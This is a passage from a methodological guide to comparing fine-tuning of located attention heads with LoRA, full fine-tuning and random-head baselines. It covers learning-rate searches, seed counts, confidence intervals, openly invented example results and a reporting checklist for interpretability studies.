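An unsuitable learning rate can also create a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on average over 15 seeds. When they chose both rates by the same search, LoRA was 0.4 points ahead, and its standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.0 to 0.7 points.

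In the pilot, the developer tries six learning rates for each method, with three seeds per rate, and picks the best rate on a validation set that is not used for the final results. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. The random set needs its own search, since heads that strongly affect the output may train best at a different rate from heads that don't.

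A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses the spread between seeds as the null for judging any effect of training, and found it roughly twice as large as the uncertainty from sampling, so a single run per method is not enough. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which comparisons based on single runs showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

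The smallest true difference that a comparison will detect four times out of five is approximately

2.8 × standard deviation across seeds × √(2 / number of seeds)

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this is 3.4 points for three seeds and 1.9 points for ten. The pilot uses ten.

**Compute.** The search for learning rates takes 72 runs and the final comparison takes 40. If each run goes through 2,000 short examples three times, it uses as much compute as up to 18,000 forward passes, and the whole pilot uses as much as about 2 million. The four earlier steps together use about as much compute as two of the 112 runs. Their share may be larger in larger models. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues found that localisation time grew faster with model size than fine-tuning time did.

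### Results that would justify going on

The developer measures accuracy on new questions like those in training, on held-out variants (such as questions about weight when training covered only length) and on unrelated tasks. Accuracy on the held-out variants is the main measure, because most methods will probably do well on questions like those in training.

The table shows invented averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations. It covers two possible cases, which differ only in the results for the random heads.

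| Method | Target behaviour | Held-out variants | Change on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0% | 58.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.1% ± 1.2 | 83.0% ± 2.1 | −4.2 ± 1.4 |
| LoRA | 93.6% ± 1.0 | 84.2% ± 1.6 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Located heads | 93.8% ± 1.1 | 88.6% ± 1.5 | −0.4 ± 0.3 |
| Random heads, if they do worse | 91.0% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 2.0 | −0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Random heads, if they do as well | 93.5% ± 1.3 | 88.1% ± 1.9 | −0.5 ± 0.4 |

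Suppose the developer decided in advance that localisation must add at least 2 points on the held-out variants to be worthwhile. The 90% interval for the difference between two methods extends t × s × √(2/n) on either side of the observed difference, where s is the pooled standard deviation, n is the number of seeds per method, and t is 1.73 when n is 10. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same formula, with a larger t for 95% confidence, to decide whether two benchmark scores really differ.

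If the random heads do worse, the located heads lead them by 5.2 points (interval 3.8 to 6.6) and lead LoRA by 4.4 points (interval 3.2 to 5.6). Both intervals lie entirely above 2 points, and performance on unrelated tasks barely drops, so a larger trial with more behaviours or a bigger model would be justified.

If the random heads do almost as well, the lead is 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.8. The whole interval is below 2 points, so the developer should stop investing in localisation. A lead of 2.4 points would be inconclusive, because its interval would run from about 1.0 to 3.8. Running more seeds could settle the question, if the developer set a maximum number beforehand.

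*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposes another useful figure, the proportion of paired runs in which one method beats the other. With the invented averages and spreads, the located heads would do better in nearly all of the ten pairs in the first case and in about six in the second.

The comparison with the random set shows whether locating the heads helped. In both cases, the located heads beat full fine-tuning and LoRA by the same margins, so a study without random heads would report the same success. Full fine-tuning trains about 400 times as many weights, and LoRA changes the weights in a different way, so neither comparison isolates the effect of choosing those heads. The random set differs from the located set only in which heads it includes. If it does equally well, the developer can get the same benefit by training any 20 heads from those layers,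 without locating any.

A real study came close to the second case. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapted Llama-3.2-3B from judging sentiment in Indonesian to judging it in four related languages with little training text. They used a method other than patching to locate heads, about 52 of 672 on average. Ablating these heads cut accuracy in Indonesian by 54%, while ablating random heads from outside the set cut it by 4%. The 54% loss falls short of the 80% threshold in step 3.

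But average accuracy in the new languages was 58.7% whether the located heads or the random ones were trained. On an unrelated topic-classification test, the model scored 68.5% after training the located heads and 70.3% after training the random ones. Full fine-tuning gave 60.1% in the new languages but only 5.0% on topics, and LoRA gave 55.1% and 32.4%. A comparison with only those two methods would have made the located heads look like an excellent choice, because it would not have shown that random heads did about as well.

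In the 1-billion-parameter model, the located heads preserved topic classification better than the random ones (69.3% against 64.3%), but accuracy in the new languages was again similar. All of these comparisons are provisional because the researchers did not tune the learning rate for each method.

### Locating the heads again

After the pilot, the developer should score the heads again in all 40 trained models, because the mechanism may move even if the other heads are frozen. This takes the equivalent of about 16,000 forward passes. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues made Mistral-7B unlearn induction. The distance between the old and new attention circuits was 1.25 when they trained all components, 1.56 when they trained the located ones and 1.59 when they trained random ones.

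The comparison needs a baseline for noise, such as the overlap between the top 20 heads found on each half of the prompts before fine-tuning. Suppose the two halves share 17 heads, and 16 of the original 20 remain in the top 20 after training the located set, but only 9 remain after full fine-tuning. Then the located set has stayed in use, but full fine-tuning has brought other heads into use.

If the located heads also failed to beat the random ones, the original scores may have identified the wrong heads to train. The developer could reasonably try once more, using heads chosen after a very light round of fine-tuning. This adds 28 runs. If these heads don't beat random ones either, the developer should stop.

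### A short reporting form

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend null baselines, tests on held-out data, several kinds of prompt and reports of negative cases. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

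The form below applies these recommendations to targeted fine-tuning. Its last row is modelled on *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit whose documentation lists the combinations its developers did not measure. A reviewer can use the right-hand column to judge a finished study.

| Item | What to report | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Model, type and number of components, prompts, corruption, metric, direction of patching | Someone else could not repeat the scoring |
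| Reliability | Overlap of the top components between halves of the prompts; error of any estimates | One ranking from one small sample |
| Concentration | Gini coefficient and an effective number, each with its null value | A high Gini coefficient with no null |
| Joint ablation | Loss from the top set and from matched random sets | The same prompts served for ranking and testing |
| Specificity | Loss on each unrelated task, with the number of questions | Only an average, or too few questions to detect a small loss |
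| Training | Number of weights trained, and the learning rates tried and chosen, for each method | One learning rate for all methods, or a best rate at the edge of the range |
| Random set | How the researchers matched it, and how many sets they drew | No random set, or a single draw |
| Results | Average, spread and number of seeds for the target, held-out variants and unrelated tasks; interval for located minus random | One seed, the best seed, or a comparison only with full fine-tuning |
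| Locating again | Overlap of the top components before and after training, with a noise baseline | The study assumes that the mechanism stayed in place |
| Plan and gaps | Thresholds set in advance, searches that failed, and anything not measured | The thresholds first appear alongside the results |
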